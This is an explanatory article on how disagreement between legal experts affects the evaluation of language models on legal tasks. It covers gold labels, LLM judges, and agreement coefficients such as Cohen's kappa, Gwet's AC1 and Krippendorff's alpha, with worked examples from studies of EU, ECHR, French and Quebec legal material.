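# Expert disagreement in legal AI evaluation and whether to preserve it

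## Expert labels and the single correct answer in legal AI evaluation

Legal AI evaluation tests language models on legal work, such as summarizing judgments, stating rules, predicting court decisions, or rewriting statutes in plain language. Much of this work has no answer that a computer can look up, so the people who run the tests ask lawyers, legal scholars, or law students to judge the models' output. Their judgments become the standard that models must meet. But experts who read the same text under the same instructions sometimes judge it differently.

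Suppose a model reads an asylum ruling and writes, "National authorities examine each application individually." Two lawyers must label the sentence as a rule of law or a fact. One labels it a rule because statutes and courts often express duties in the plain present tense, while the other labels it a fact because it describes what authorities do and contains no "must." Neither has misread the sentence, but the evaluation spreadsheet has only one column for the correct answer, so the model's score depends on whose label is entered.

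The example is fictional, but researchers have run into this problem. In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) had two legally trained people grade legal propositions (statements of what the law is) that language models had drawn from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A valid proposition needed a component called the object, which had to be normative and not factual. The two graders agreed closely overall, but the object was a significant source of disagreement.

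### How an evaluation turns judgments into a score

Xu and colleagues took 50 paragraphs from ten decisions, half of them well established and half recent, because a model may have memorized material about famous cases. The experts graded one proposition per paragraph from each of two models, so the evaluation had 100 items, or individual things to judge.

Graders then receive written instructions. LP-Eval used a rubric, a list of criteria that graders assess separately. Two European law professors supplied the criteria in interviews, experts tried out a draft on sample outputs, and a computational linguist turned the result into guidelines. A grader first checks for three required components, including the object, then rates five qualities such as conciseness and fidelity to the source, and finally gives an overall grade from 1 to 3. Other instructions specify more of the procedure. In *Legal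 Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), which concerns the passages that models pick out to explain a court's ruling, experts first read the legal article that the court had found violated, then judged the passages and marked their confidence in their answers with a letter for low, medium or high. The researchers found no guidelines in the literature that fitted the task, so they wrote their own for one of their two experts.

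Anyone who labels or grades texts under such instructions is an annotator. In law, annotators range from students to experienced lawyers. The LP-Eval annotators were a final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law. Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023), in *Annotators-in-the-loop*, worked with nine licensed lawyers, who had three to 23 years of professional experience, to divide Italian civil judgments into sections. Zanoli and colleagues advise caution about using law students, partly because a student's expertise is hard to establish.

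Each annotator's answer on an item is a label, and when labels differ, someone has to decide what to record. One method is adjudication, in which another person or a discussion resolves the disagreement. Zanoli and colleagues describe a common version in legal work, in which a small group annotates the same text and a more expert annotator resolves the discrepancies. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, an arbiter corrected the annotators' labels in a revision round. Another method is aggregation, which needs no extra person because it combines the labels by a formula, such as a majority vote or an average. A majority vote can't resolve a disagreement between only two annotators. The result of either method is the gold label, the single answer recorded as correct for that item. The answers an evaluation treats as correct are its ground truth, whether or not each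 question has only one correct answer.

If the model had to pick from fixed answers, its score is often the share of items on which it matched the gold label. If it wrote free text, the result is the experts' grades, such as the overall average of 2.5 out of 3 for the propositions in LP-Eval. A reader who sees only such a figure can't tell whether the experts agreed on every item or disagreed on a third of them.

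Without the individual labels, no one can reconstruct the arguments later. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, give an example from outside law, a widely used data set that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its labels come from a field guide. The poisonous class includes mushrooms of unknown edibility, but the data set does not record which ones they are. Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth results from choices like this, and that researchers ought to report them. Legal researchers have done this poorly. Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, examined how the makers of legal machine-learning data sets handled disagreement and found that none of the data sets kept any record of it. The accompanying publications often gave little information about how the initial labels became the gold standard.

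Expert time is expensive, so many evaluations now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models. The usual way to check whether its grades can be trusted is to have experts grade a sample of the same items and compare. In LP-Eval, Xu and colleagues tried three models as judges, and two of them gave every proposition the maximum score. Without the human labels, a developer could have taken this for excellent work by the models under test. The third judge came close to the experts' grades, but it did not share their tendency to rate propositions from well-established cases higher than those from recent ones.

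The human labels also have to be independent of the machine's. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and describes a shift from people who produce labels to people who check labels that a machine has proposed. These workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it. A lawyer's label may therefore be a weak test of an LLM judge if the lawyer sees the judge's grade first. Even with independent labels, the problem of the asylum sentence remains, because an LLM judge can't match two experts who disagree.

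### Concrete and abstract criteria

How often experts disagree depends a good deal on what they have to decide. An annotator can check a concrete criterion directly in the text. For example, Zanoli and colleagues had a label for the part of a judgment that names the court and the parties. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), seven licensed Korean lawyers checked model-written legal reasoning against lists of issues, 300 in total across 44 problems. They marked whether the model's answer covered each issue and whether it reached the right conclusion on it, but were not asked to rate the reasoning as a whole.

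Abstract criteria, such as whether a sentence states a norm or whether a simplified text keeps its legal meaning, require the annotator to interpret a legal concept. Suppose a statute requires a company to report a data breach "without undue delay," and a plain-language version uses "quickly" instead. One lawyer may find the new wording faithful enough for its readers, while another may object that it drops the original's allowance for justified delay. Choosing between them requires a view on the legal effect of "undue" in the statute and on how much precision a lay reader is owed, neither of which is visible in the text.

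The designer of an evaluation may not find out which criteria are concrete until lawyers try them on real documents. Separating the reasoning in a judgment from the decision sounds concrete, and Italian judgments have a closing section for the ruling, under a heading that means "for these reasons." But judges often announce a decision early, in the middle of the reasoning that leads to it. Zanoli and colleagues report that their annotators had to discuss this as a group before agreeing that a passage of decision could sit inside a section of reasoning.

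### Labels that come from a court

Some legal data sets take their labels from judges instead of hired annotators. In case outcome classification, a model reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the court found a violation of a legal provision. The gold label is what the court held. Several data sets used in later research on expert disagreement contain judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights.

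These labels reflect the court's procedure. An applicant alleges that a state has violated one or more articles of the Convention, and the judges typically examine only those articles (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023, *From Dissonance to Insights*). According to the European Court of Human Rights, the number of judges varies. A single judge deals with manifestly inadmissible applications, and a committee of three can rule, if it is unanimous, where well-established case law already covers the matter. A chamber of seven decides by majority vote, and a Grand Chamber of 17 sits in exceptional cases.

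Judges in the minority can publish their reasons. In *Case of Urechean and Pavlicenco v. the Republic of Moldova*, Šikuta, Pardalos and Grițco (2014) dissented from the majority's finding of a violation of Article 6, which protects the right to a fair trial. The case seemed to them to be the first in which the Court had examined certain Article 6 guarantees against a head of state's domestic immunity. A data set that stores only outcomes would label this case "violation", and a model that answered "no violation" would score zero on it, even though three of the judges reached the same conclusion.

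*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) added the judges' votes to a collection of about 11,000 European Court of Human Rights cases. Counting each article allegedly violated as a separate decision gave 17,604 decisions, of which around 7 percent were split. In most split chamber votes, one judge dissented from the other six. The 7 percent figure may understate how often judges disagree on open legal questions, because it includes decisions by three-judge committees, which must be unanimous and handle matters that earlier cases have already settled.

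Court labels have an advantage over annotators' labels because the question "what did the Court hold?" has one correct answer. The majority's ruling is binding, and a dissent does not change the outcome. This advantage disappears when researchers study the reasons behind a prediction. A model can predict an outcome correctly from irrelevant details, so researchers also want to know whether it relied on the facts that a lawyer would use. To check this, they need rationales, the passages that an expert or a model marks as the reasons for a conclusion. In the 2023 study, Xu and colleagues gave two specialists in human rights law the facts of 40 cases and the articles allegedly violated, then asked them to predict each outcome and highlight the text that supported their prediction. The two agreed only weakly on what to highlight, and there is no court vote to settle which of them was right.

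### From noise to information

Language researchers long regarded disagreements between annotators as mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, trace this attitude to the period before the 1990s, when domain experts annotated narrow tasks that were assumed to have one correct solution each. Data sets still commonly come with a figure for inter-annotator agreement, which measures how consistently different annotators label the same items, often with a correction for chance. On the traditional view, a low figure points to bad instructions or poorly trained annotators, and the remedy is better instructions and more training.

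Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, attacked this view with evidence from medical texts. Annotators read sentences with two highlighted terms and chose the relation between them. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, the annotators agreed. Another sentence said that when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer from this that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't quite say so, and the annotators split. Their disagreement showed that the sentence was vague, which a gold label would have hidden.

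Their results on expertise matter at least as much for law. The medical experts agreed on only 30 percent of the sentences. They were also far more likely than lay annotators to see a relation that a sentence did not express, because they knew from their training that it was true. A lawyer who knows the duty behind "authorities examine each application individually" may well read that duty into the sentence. The method is hard to copy in law, however, because Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 annotators per sentence before the spread of answers stabilized, and legal studies often have two. With only two lawyers, researchers can't tell from a disagreement whether the item is contestable or one of the lawyers made a mistake.

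In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to the scoring of models. They attributed disagreement to differences between annotators, ambiguous items, and circumstances, since the same person may answer differently on another day. Other researchers had proposed testing systems only on easy items that annotators agree about. Basile and colleagues objected that this might produce better scores but would hide what the task is really like.

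In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that reflect plausible readings rather than errors such as lapses of attention. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both hold. Plank accepts a single answer where people largely agree, for instance on whether an image contains a bird, and concedes that separating errors from real variation remains an open problem. Law adds a further complication because courts exist in large part to decide which of two readings will prevail. Once a court has decided, a lawyer can reasonably call the other reading wrong, but a lawyer who does so before the ruling is making a forecast or an argument.

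Xu and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, go beyond Plank and hold that variation is worth preserving for its own sake, but Munir and colleagues conclude from their review that current annotation practice still treats disagreement largely as noise. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* uses the term "weak perspectivism" for collecting and analyzing individual labels, and "strong perspectivism" for also using them to train or test models.

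Anyone who builds or assesses a legal evaluation has to ask what they can measure when experts disagree, and whether the model's score should reflect that disagreement. An evaluator can take a strong interest in measuring disagreement and still leave it out of the score, by keeping every lawyer's label on file but scoring models against a single label.

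## How agreement between experts is measured and what the figures can hide

The simplest measure of agreement between two lawyers who have labeled the same items is percent agreement, the share of items on which their labels match. But some labels would match even if neither lawyer had read the texts. Two people who each answer "yes" at random nine times in ten will both say "yes" to 81 percent of the questions and both say "no" to 1 percent, so they will agree on 82 percent. Researchers therefore usually add a coefficient, which corrects percent agreement for chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement. For most coefficients, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

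Nobody can observe chance agreement directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that it is derived from a model of how annotators would assign labels if they were not responding to the same thing in the texts. Agreement coefficients differ mainly in which model they use, and they can give very different figures for the same labels.

### Cohen's kappa on a real table

The best-known coefficient, Cohen's kappa, suits two annotators who sort the same items into categories without an order, such as "yes" and "no":

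kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the annotators would match if they chose labels independently, with each annotator using each label as often as they actually did.

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed for this calculation. For each of 1,015 passages from court decisions, two annotators trained in French law decided whether the court had applied a given article of the Civil Code without naming it.

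| | Annotator 2: yes | Annotator 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: yes | 425 | 83 | 508 |
| Annotator 1: no | 256 | 251 | 507 |
| Total | 681 | 334 | 1,015 |

The two experts gave the same answer on 425 + 251 = 676 passages, or 66.6 percent. Annotator 1 said "yes" to 50.0 percent of the passages and Annotator 2 to 67.1 percent. If they had answered independently at those rates, both would have said "yes" to 33.6 percent of passages and "no" to 16.4 percent, so expected agreement is 50.0 percent. Kappa is then (0.666 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500), or 0.33, which means the experts achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

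The table also shows that Annotator 2 said "yes" 173 more times than Annotator 1, which the kappa of 0.33 does not reveal. Given that difference, at least 173 of the 339 disagreements were unavoidable, whichever passages the two had in mind, and kappa could not have gone above 0.66. About half of the disagreement therefore comes from one expert's greater readiness to say "yes", and a clearer threshold in the instructions might reduce it. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, describe a bias index that measures this by dividing the difference between the counts of the two kinds of disagreement by the number of items. Here it is 0.17, ignoring the sign. They also discuss the odd fact that a difference in the annotators' rates can raise kappa. If both French experts had said "yes" equally often and still agreed on 66.6 percent of passages, kappa would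 have been 0.31.

### Coefficients for other kinds of labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. Expected agreement comes from the overall share of each label, pooled across annotators. The same number of annotators must label each item.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is more flexible because it works with any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. On a scale from 1 to 3, for example, a researcher can count a 1 against a 3 as a worse disagreement than a 2 against a 3. When two annotators give complete, unordered labels, alpha is close but not identical to Cohen's kappa, because alpha pools the annotators' labels before calculating expected disagreement. James (2026), in *Counting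 on Consensus*, treats the two as equal in this case. On the French table, alpha is 0.31.

Weighted kappa can be used for two annotators and an ordered scale, and it treats near misses as partial agreement. Correlation is a poor substitute because, as James points out, two annotators' scores can correlate perfectly and still differ systematically. For example, a strict lawyer might give every text exactly one point less than a lenient colleague.

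Annotators who highlight passages have to choose where each passage begins and ends, as well as what to label it. Krippendorff's unitized alpha, the version for such data, measures disagreement by the length of text on which the annotators differ, so two highlights that mostly overlap count as a partial match. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, used it to measure agreement on types of argument in 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. A simpler option is the F1 score, which treats one annotator's highlights as correct and scores the other's against them, but doesn't correct for chance agreement.

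Gwet's AC1 suits unordered labels from two or more annotators, and researchers mostly choose it when one label is far more common than the others. A weighted version, AC2, covers ordered scales. For two annotators and two labels,

AC1 = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − e), where e = 2p(1 − p)

and p is the average of the two annotators' shares of "yes". In the French study p is 0.586, so e is 0.485 and AC1 is 0.35, close to kappa. The two coefficients come apart when nearly every item gets the same label.

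### When nearly every item gets the same label

Two experts might check 100 legal propositions for a required component and each find it missing in five, with only two propositions in common. They would then agree that it is missing in two and present in 92, and disagree on the other six, so percent agreement would be 94%.

Expected agreement for kappa is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. With observed agreement of 0.94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. For AC1, expected agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.93. The same 200 answers therefore give a kappa that looks weak and an AC1 that looks nearly perfect.

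When one label is very common, percent agreement can be high while kappa is low. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, or the kappa paradox. If two experts each answer "present" 95 times in 100, we would expect them to agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 9.5 percentage points they achieve, so each disagreement lowers it sharply.

Legal data often look like this. To check their selection of passages, Floro and colleagues had the same two annotators label 100 passages that a model had rejected. One answered "no" to all of them and the other to 98. They agreed on 98 percent, but kappa is 0, as it must be when only one annotator varies their answers. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, three law students agreed on 89 percent of text spans when they marked legal powers, with an alpha of 0.25. Another three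 agreed on 91 percent when they marked if-then statements, with an alpha of 0.78. Powers were rare. Each student marked between 18 and 28 of them, and nobody marked the other 230 spans, so most of the 89 percent was agreement that a span was not a power.

Shankar and Bangdiwala build on work on the paradox by Cicchetti and Feinstein, who proposed reporting agreement separately for each label. Agreement on a label is twice the number of items on which both annotators used it, divided by the total number of times they used it. In the invented case, the experts used "missing" ten times between them, and four of those labels matched the other expert's label for the same item, so agreement on "missing" is 40 percent. Agreement on "present" is 97 percent. These two figures describe the situation better than either coefficient because they show that the experts have no trouble recognizing an ordinary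 proposition but mostly disagree about which ones are defective.

### The dispute over AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argued that kappa corrects too much for chance. On this view, two annotators agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, whereas kappa's formula allows for chance in every label. If a model included the component in 95 propositions and the experts saw this, hardly any of their agreement is due to chance.

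Nobody can tell from the data which labels are guesses, so Gwet estimated their number from the balance of the labels. The more even the split, the more guessing it suggests. Since a guess between two labels matches half the time, the estimate of chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of labels in one category. Gwet then ran simulations in which 95 percent of items had the trait and each annotator guessed on 5 percent of items. AC1 came within 1 percent of the true reliability on average, while kappa fell 32 to 39 percent below it.

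Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, replied that 2p(1 − p) is also the probability that two independent annotators with the same rate of "yes" will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given percent agreement it rises as the labels become more unbalanced. In their example, two annotators each say "yes" to 90 percent of items and disagree as often as those rates permit. They still agree on 80 percent of items, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. Vach and Gerke also object that Gwet defined the true reliability in the simulations using the same model of guessing from which AC1 is derived, so AC1 would be expected to come closest to it.

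Gwet's premise about guessing also fits legal work badly. The French experts split their answers fairly evenly, which is little evidence of guessing because a court may well have applied the article in about half of the passages.

The table adds two variations on the invented case. In the first, the experts never mark the same component as missing. In the second, a grader who marks everything "present" replaces one of the experts.

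| Who is compared | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "missing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts who coincide on two missing components | 94 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 40% |
| Two experts who coincide on none | 90 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |
| One expert and a grader who always answers "present" | 95 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0% |

The grader who always answers "present" gets a higher AC1 with an expert than the experts get with each other. An LLM judge can also get high agreement by always giving the same answer. In LP-Eval, the study of model-written legal propositions, the experts' average for fidelity was 2.95 out of 3, so about 95 percent or more of their marks were the maximum. A judge that always gives 3 would match nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues set aside the two judges that did this because their scores had no variance. Anyone can check for variance before calculating a coefficient.

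AC1 is still useful because kappa is erratic on lopsided data. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found this with two annotators who rated extracted legal reasoning. Where one rating dominated, kappa could swing widely and even turn negative, so the study relied on AC2. On another measure in the same study, where the counts were well spread, a weighted kappa reached 0.91. But AC1 and AC2 measure something different from kappa, and neither AC1 nor kappa reveals much about agreement on the rare label. Evaluations of legal text usually aim to find defective outputs, so agreement on the label for defects should be reported separately.

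### What counts as one item

Before calculating any of these figures, a researcher has to decide what counts as one item. It may be a word, a passage, a whole document or all the answers to a rubric together, and this choice can change the result as much as the choice of coefficient.

*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* compared three ways of counting agreement on the same final annotations. Alpha for if-then statements was 0.80 when one highlight inside another counted as agreement, 0.64 when the highlights had to match to within ten characters, and 0.57 when the researchers counted individual words. For legal powers, the same three methods gave 0.64, 0.55 and 0.74, so no single method was the strictest for every category. The researchers left out unmarked scraps of text, such as a full stop followed by a number, because counting them as agreement would have raised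 the figures.

Agreement figures for larger units of text can hide disagreement about their parts. Koref and colleagues asked their annotators whether each Czech decision as a whole was formalistic, meaning that the court kept closely to the wording of the rules, and obtained a kappa of 0.65. For the types of argument within the paragraphs, unitized alpha ranged from about 0.95 for references to case law to about 0.20 for arguments from practical consequences. Kappa and unitized alpha are different coefficients, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but a reader who saw only the 0.65 would not suspect that agreement varied so much by type of argument.

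Agreement figures hide the most disagreement when they pool a rubric's criteria. Suppose the experts in the invented case also check two other components and both find them in every proposition. Over all 300 pairs of answers, agreement rises to 98 percent and AC1 to 0.98, although the experts still agree on only two of the eight propositions that at least one of them found defective. Xu and colleagues report the single AC1 for LP-Eval as 0.96 in one place and 0.94 in another. It likewise does not show the experts' disagreement over whether a proposition had a normative object.

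Pooling criteria can inflate kappa. Suppose two experts answer at random on two criteria with 100 items each. Each expert says "yes" 90 percent of the time on one criterion and 10 percent of the time on the other. Their agreement is 82 percent on each criterion, exactly what chance predicts, so kappa is 0 for both. When the criteria are pooled, each expert has said "yes" half the time, so expected agreement drops to 50 percent and kappa rises to 0.64, even though the experts agree only that one criterion usually gets a "yes" and the other a "no".

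Agreement also depends on when it is measured. In the EU study, alpha for prohibitions was 0.49 when the students worked independently, 0.71 after they learned where they disagreed and revised their labels, and 0.98 after an arbiter made corrections. Only the 0.49 measures how much people agree when they read the same instructions and work separately.

### Two annotators and a few dozen items

A coefficient from a sample is an estimate, and its confidence interval gives the range of values compatible with the data. With 1,015 passages, the 95 percent interval for the French kappa runs from about 0.28 to 0.39. In the invented case with 100 propositions, kappa is 0.37 and its interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.77, which covers everything from no agreement beyond chance to quite good agreement. The interval is this wide because kappa depends heavily on the eight propositions where at least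 one expert found a component missing. If each expert still found five components missing but they coincided on three instead of two, kappa would be 0.58, and if they coincided on one, it would be 0.16.

AC1 has a much narrower interval here, from about 0.88 to 0.99. That is an advantage if AC1 measures what the researcher wants to know, but the experts' agreement on "missing" remains just as uncertain.

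With fewer items, even the interval becomes unreliable. In Gwet's simulations with 20 items, the usual formula put the variance of kappa at about a fifth of its actual size on average, so an interval from such a study would be far too narrow. Rare labels cause a similar problem inside large data sets. Koref and colleagues reported agreement separately for two parts of their annotation. For arguments from the wording of a statute, the figure was 0.54 in one part and 0.28 in the other. Only 108 of the data set's 9,183 paragraphs contain an argument of that type, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

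These intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of annotators. Gwet (2008) notes in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that earlier methods allowed for the selection of items but ignored the selection of annotators. The French interval covers how agreement might change if the same two experts judged other passages, but not how it might change with two other experts, which is what most readers want to know. A study with three annotators gives some idea of this. For prohibitions in EU legislation, the three possible pairs of students had initial kappas of 0.68, 0.43 and 0.33, so if the project had hired only two of them, it could have reported any one of those numbers.

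### "Fair", "moderate" and "substantial"

Many papers describe their coefficient with a word. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the limits were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* presents their scale alongside Altman's version, in which 0.15 is "poor" instead of "slight" and 0.70 is "good" instead of "substantial". Krippendorff is stricter, asking for an alpha of at least 0.800 and allowing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800.

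The word for a given level of agreement depends on the scale, and authors don't always follow the scale. Floro and colleagues call their 0.33 "moderate", but it is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. The 0.65 for Czech decisions is "substantial" on that scale, but would fall just short of Krippendorff's lower limit if that limit were applied to kappa.

The labels on the Landis and Koch scale become misleading when researchers apply them to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which used diagnoses of personality disorders, one set of ratings had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On the scale, agreement on the same diagnoses is moderate by kappa and substantial by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, since Landis and Koch made it for kappa and AC1 is usually higher.

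Comparing an agreement score with scores from similar legal work is more informative than describing it with a word. According to *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, Braun's survey of 29 publications on legal data sets found an average of 0.76 for Cohen's kappa and about 0.68 for both Fleiss' kappa and alpha, with no alpha above 0.78. The comparison is still rough because these averages mix easy and hard tasks. A kappa of 0.6 could be good for an abstract criterion but bad for finding the names of the parties.

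### What a report of agreement should contain

It is most useful to publish the individual labels, as Koref and colleagues did. The next best option is a table of counts for each criterion, like the French one. With two annotators and two labels, the table has only four counts, and a reader can use them to calculate every agreement coefficient, see which expert said "yes" more often and calculate agreement on the rare label. The counts can usually be published even when the texts are confidential.

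Percent agreement should appear next to at least one coefficient, so that readers don't have to do the arithmetic. The coefficient should have its full name, because "kappa" alone could mean Cohen's, Fleiss' or a weighted version. Some recent studies outside law already report both kinds of figure. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) gives percent agreement, Cohen's kappa and AC1 because its labels were heavily skewed, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha and kappa with raw agreement for a similar reason. Legal evaluations should also report agreement on each label, and should give all of these figures by criterion, with any pooled figure only as a supplement.

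A reader also needs to know what counted as an item and as a match, how many items and annotators there were, and what legal training the annotators had. The figures should come from the labels annotators gave before any discussion or correction. If the report also includes figures from revised labels, it should identify who changed the labels and what that person could see. Each coefficient needs a confidence interval, with a note on whether the interval accounts for the choice of annotators. If some annotators labeled part of the material twice, the report should also include how well their two sets of labels agree.

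Finally, the report should include some of the disputed items. James stresses that agreement is evidence of consistency but doesn't establish that the annotators measured the right thing. Two lawyers who treat every sentence containing "must" as a norm will agree almost perfectly, but both will be wrong about sentences like "the applicant must have known." A low coefficient is just as ambiguous, and readers need to see the sentences to judge what caused it.

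## Which criteria legal experts disagree on and why abstract ones are hard

Legal experts tend to disagree more about abstract criteria than concrete ones, but exceptions show that abstraction is only part of the explanation. The two experts in LP-Eval reported very high agreement overall but still differed over whether a statement was normative.

### Legal propositions and the missing object

Lawyers need legal propositions to establish what the law is. Scholars write them for textbooks and commentaries. In the United States, editors at legal publishers also write them as headnotes, short statements of law that accompany a published decision. A proposition may have several valid wordings, but a small change can alter its legal meaning, so Xu and colleagues could not score the models against a single reference text.

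In one of their examples, a model read a paragraph about enforcing a sentence in another member state and wrote that an article of an EU framework decision imposes a general duty on that state to recognize and execute the judgment. A statement about a duty is clearly normative, so it has the required object, and the experts also found the other two required components, a stance and a specification. The proposition got full marks for fact independence, conciseness, generality and fidelity, but 2 out of 3 for source independence, presumably because it names the article. Its overall grade was 3.

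The experts found a stance and a specification in all 100 propositions. Five propositions were invalid, in each case because the object was missing.

The paper reports five invalid propositions out of 100 in one passage and five out of 200 in another, although the experts graded only 100. The 200 may be the number of verdicts, since each of the two experts judged every proposition. If so, and both counts are right, the five "invalid" verdicts fell on five different propositions, and the experts never both rejected the same one. AC1 for the object would still be about 0.95, because AC1 stays high when one answer is very common. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), where three legal analysts checked ten citations, AC1 was 0.85 even though Fleiss' kappa was −0.07.

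The LP-Eval experts therefore disagreed on only one required component, the object, but the evidence may consist of just five propositions. Xu and colleagues released the individual labels, so anyone can check this.

### An LLM judge that nearly matches the experts

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, was the only LP-Eval judge whose grades varied. Its agreement (AC1) was 0.91 with one expert and 0.93 with the other, compared with 0.94 between the experts. When the researchers asked it for an overall grade without the intermediate steps, agreement fell to 0.85. They concluded that the rubric brought the model's grades closer to the experts' grades.

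The paper's main text does not specify which marks these figures cover, which affects how impressive they are. In a rough reconstruction of the experts' marks from the published means and standard deviations, nearly all the marks for fidelity were the maximum, compared with about 55 percent of the overall grades and 40 percent of the marks for source independence. A judge that always gave the maximum, as the other two models did, would therefore match about 55 percent of the overall grades, and nearly 80 percent of the answers over the whole rubric, including the three components.

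If the 0.91 and 0.93 refer to the overall grade alone, GPT-OSS did much better than a judge that always gives the maximum. If they cover the whole rubric, some of the agreement comes from criteria on which nearly every answer was the same. In that case, the fall to 0.85 could reflect a harder criterion rather than the loss of the intermediate steps. Reporting the AC1 of the two judges that never varied would have given readers a baseline.

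GPT-OSS had also written half of the propositions it graded. The experts gave propositions from well-established cases a higher average overall grade than the rest (2.66 against 2.35), but GPT-OSS's grades did not show this preference. The gap in the experts' grades was largest for source independence (2.52 against 2.11) and very small for fidelity, where almost every mark was a 3. High average agreement is therefore weak evidence that the judge can grade the criteria on which propositions vary. It is even weaker evidence for the object, because a judge that failed to detect any missing object would have made at most five mistakes.

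### Several kinds of norm and a shifting line between law and fact

The legal experts who reviewed the LP-Eval results pointed out that legal norms have different subtypes, which may have confused the annotators. A duty is easy to recognize as a norm, but law also includes definitions, powers and rules about when other rules apply. Suppose a model writes, "An undertaking is any entity engaged in an economic activity." The sentence imposes no duty and reads like a description, but EU competition rules bind undertakings, so the definition determines who must obey them. An annotator who thinks of norms as duties will mark the object as missing, while one who counts any statement with legal consequences will mark it as present.

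The law students in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* had to go further and sort norms into subtypes. Their initial alpha was 0.71 for permissions and 0.69 for obligations, but only 0.25 for powers. The study defines a power as the authority to impose obligations, permissions or prohibitions on others. In its example, a member state "must establish a framework of deterrence and sanctions", which a reader could just as well take for an obligation. The study also separates rights from permissions by whether someone can revoke them, which an annotator may not be able to tell from a single provision.

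LP-Eval's annotators only had to decide whether a statement was normative, without making these distinctions. Instructions that listed definitions and powers among the accepted norms might therefore have prevented some disagreement, even if nobody could agree on how to tell a power from an obligation.

The same sentence can be law in one setting and fact in another, and a list of subtypes would not help with such cases. "Under Swedish law, the tenant may end the lease with three months' notice" states a rule if a Swedish court is deciding a dispute over the lease. The Court of Justice of the European Union, however, interprets EU law and generally takes national law as the national court describes it, so in one of its decisions the sentence may be part of the background, much like the facts of the dispute. An annotator who sees only the sentence has to guess whether it was used as law or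 fact.

Annotators can find facts reliably when a judgment presents them as facts. For *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), two people independently marked the function of passages in each of ten cases. Their agreement, measured by unitized alpha, was 0.88 for background facts, 0.61 for rules and 0.57 for analysis. It was lowest, at 0.45, for procedural history, the account of earlier steps in the litigation. Procedural history sounds factual, but a passage about a lower court's ruling may also state the rule that the court applied. With only ten cases, the exact figures are uncertain.

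### Strict and lenient readers of the same clause

Experts can also agree on a definition but disagree about how much is needed to meet it. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) examines whether simplified texts keep their legal meaning. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote passages from Quebec home and car insurance forms in simpler French, and five law students judged 297 of the rewritten passages.

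Ordinary synonyms can change a text's legal effect. In everyday language "automobile" and "vehicle" mean much the same, but in Quebec law a vehicle can also be human-powered, so the word covers a bicycle. Beauchemin and colleagues therefore defined legal meaning by how well the new text conveys the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. The students practiced on 15 passages, received feedback, and then scored each pair from 1 to 10. Most were reluctant to call two texts equivalent, so a 10 meant only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved".

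The five students' alpha for legal meaning was 0.10, with 26 percent agreement. The same students reached an alpha of 0.55 when they sorted the passages into 18 legal types, such as exclusions from coverage. Sorting also requires legal knowledge, so a lack of it can't fully explain the low agreement on legal meaning. Agreement was also low on a question that wasn't legal, whether the new text was easier to read, where alpha was only 0.18.

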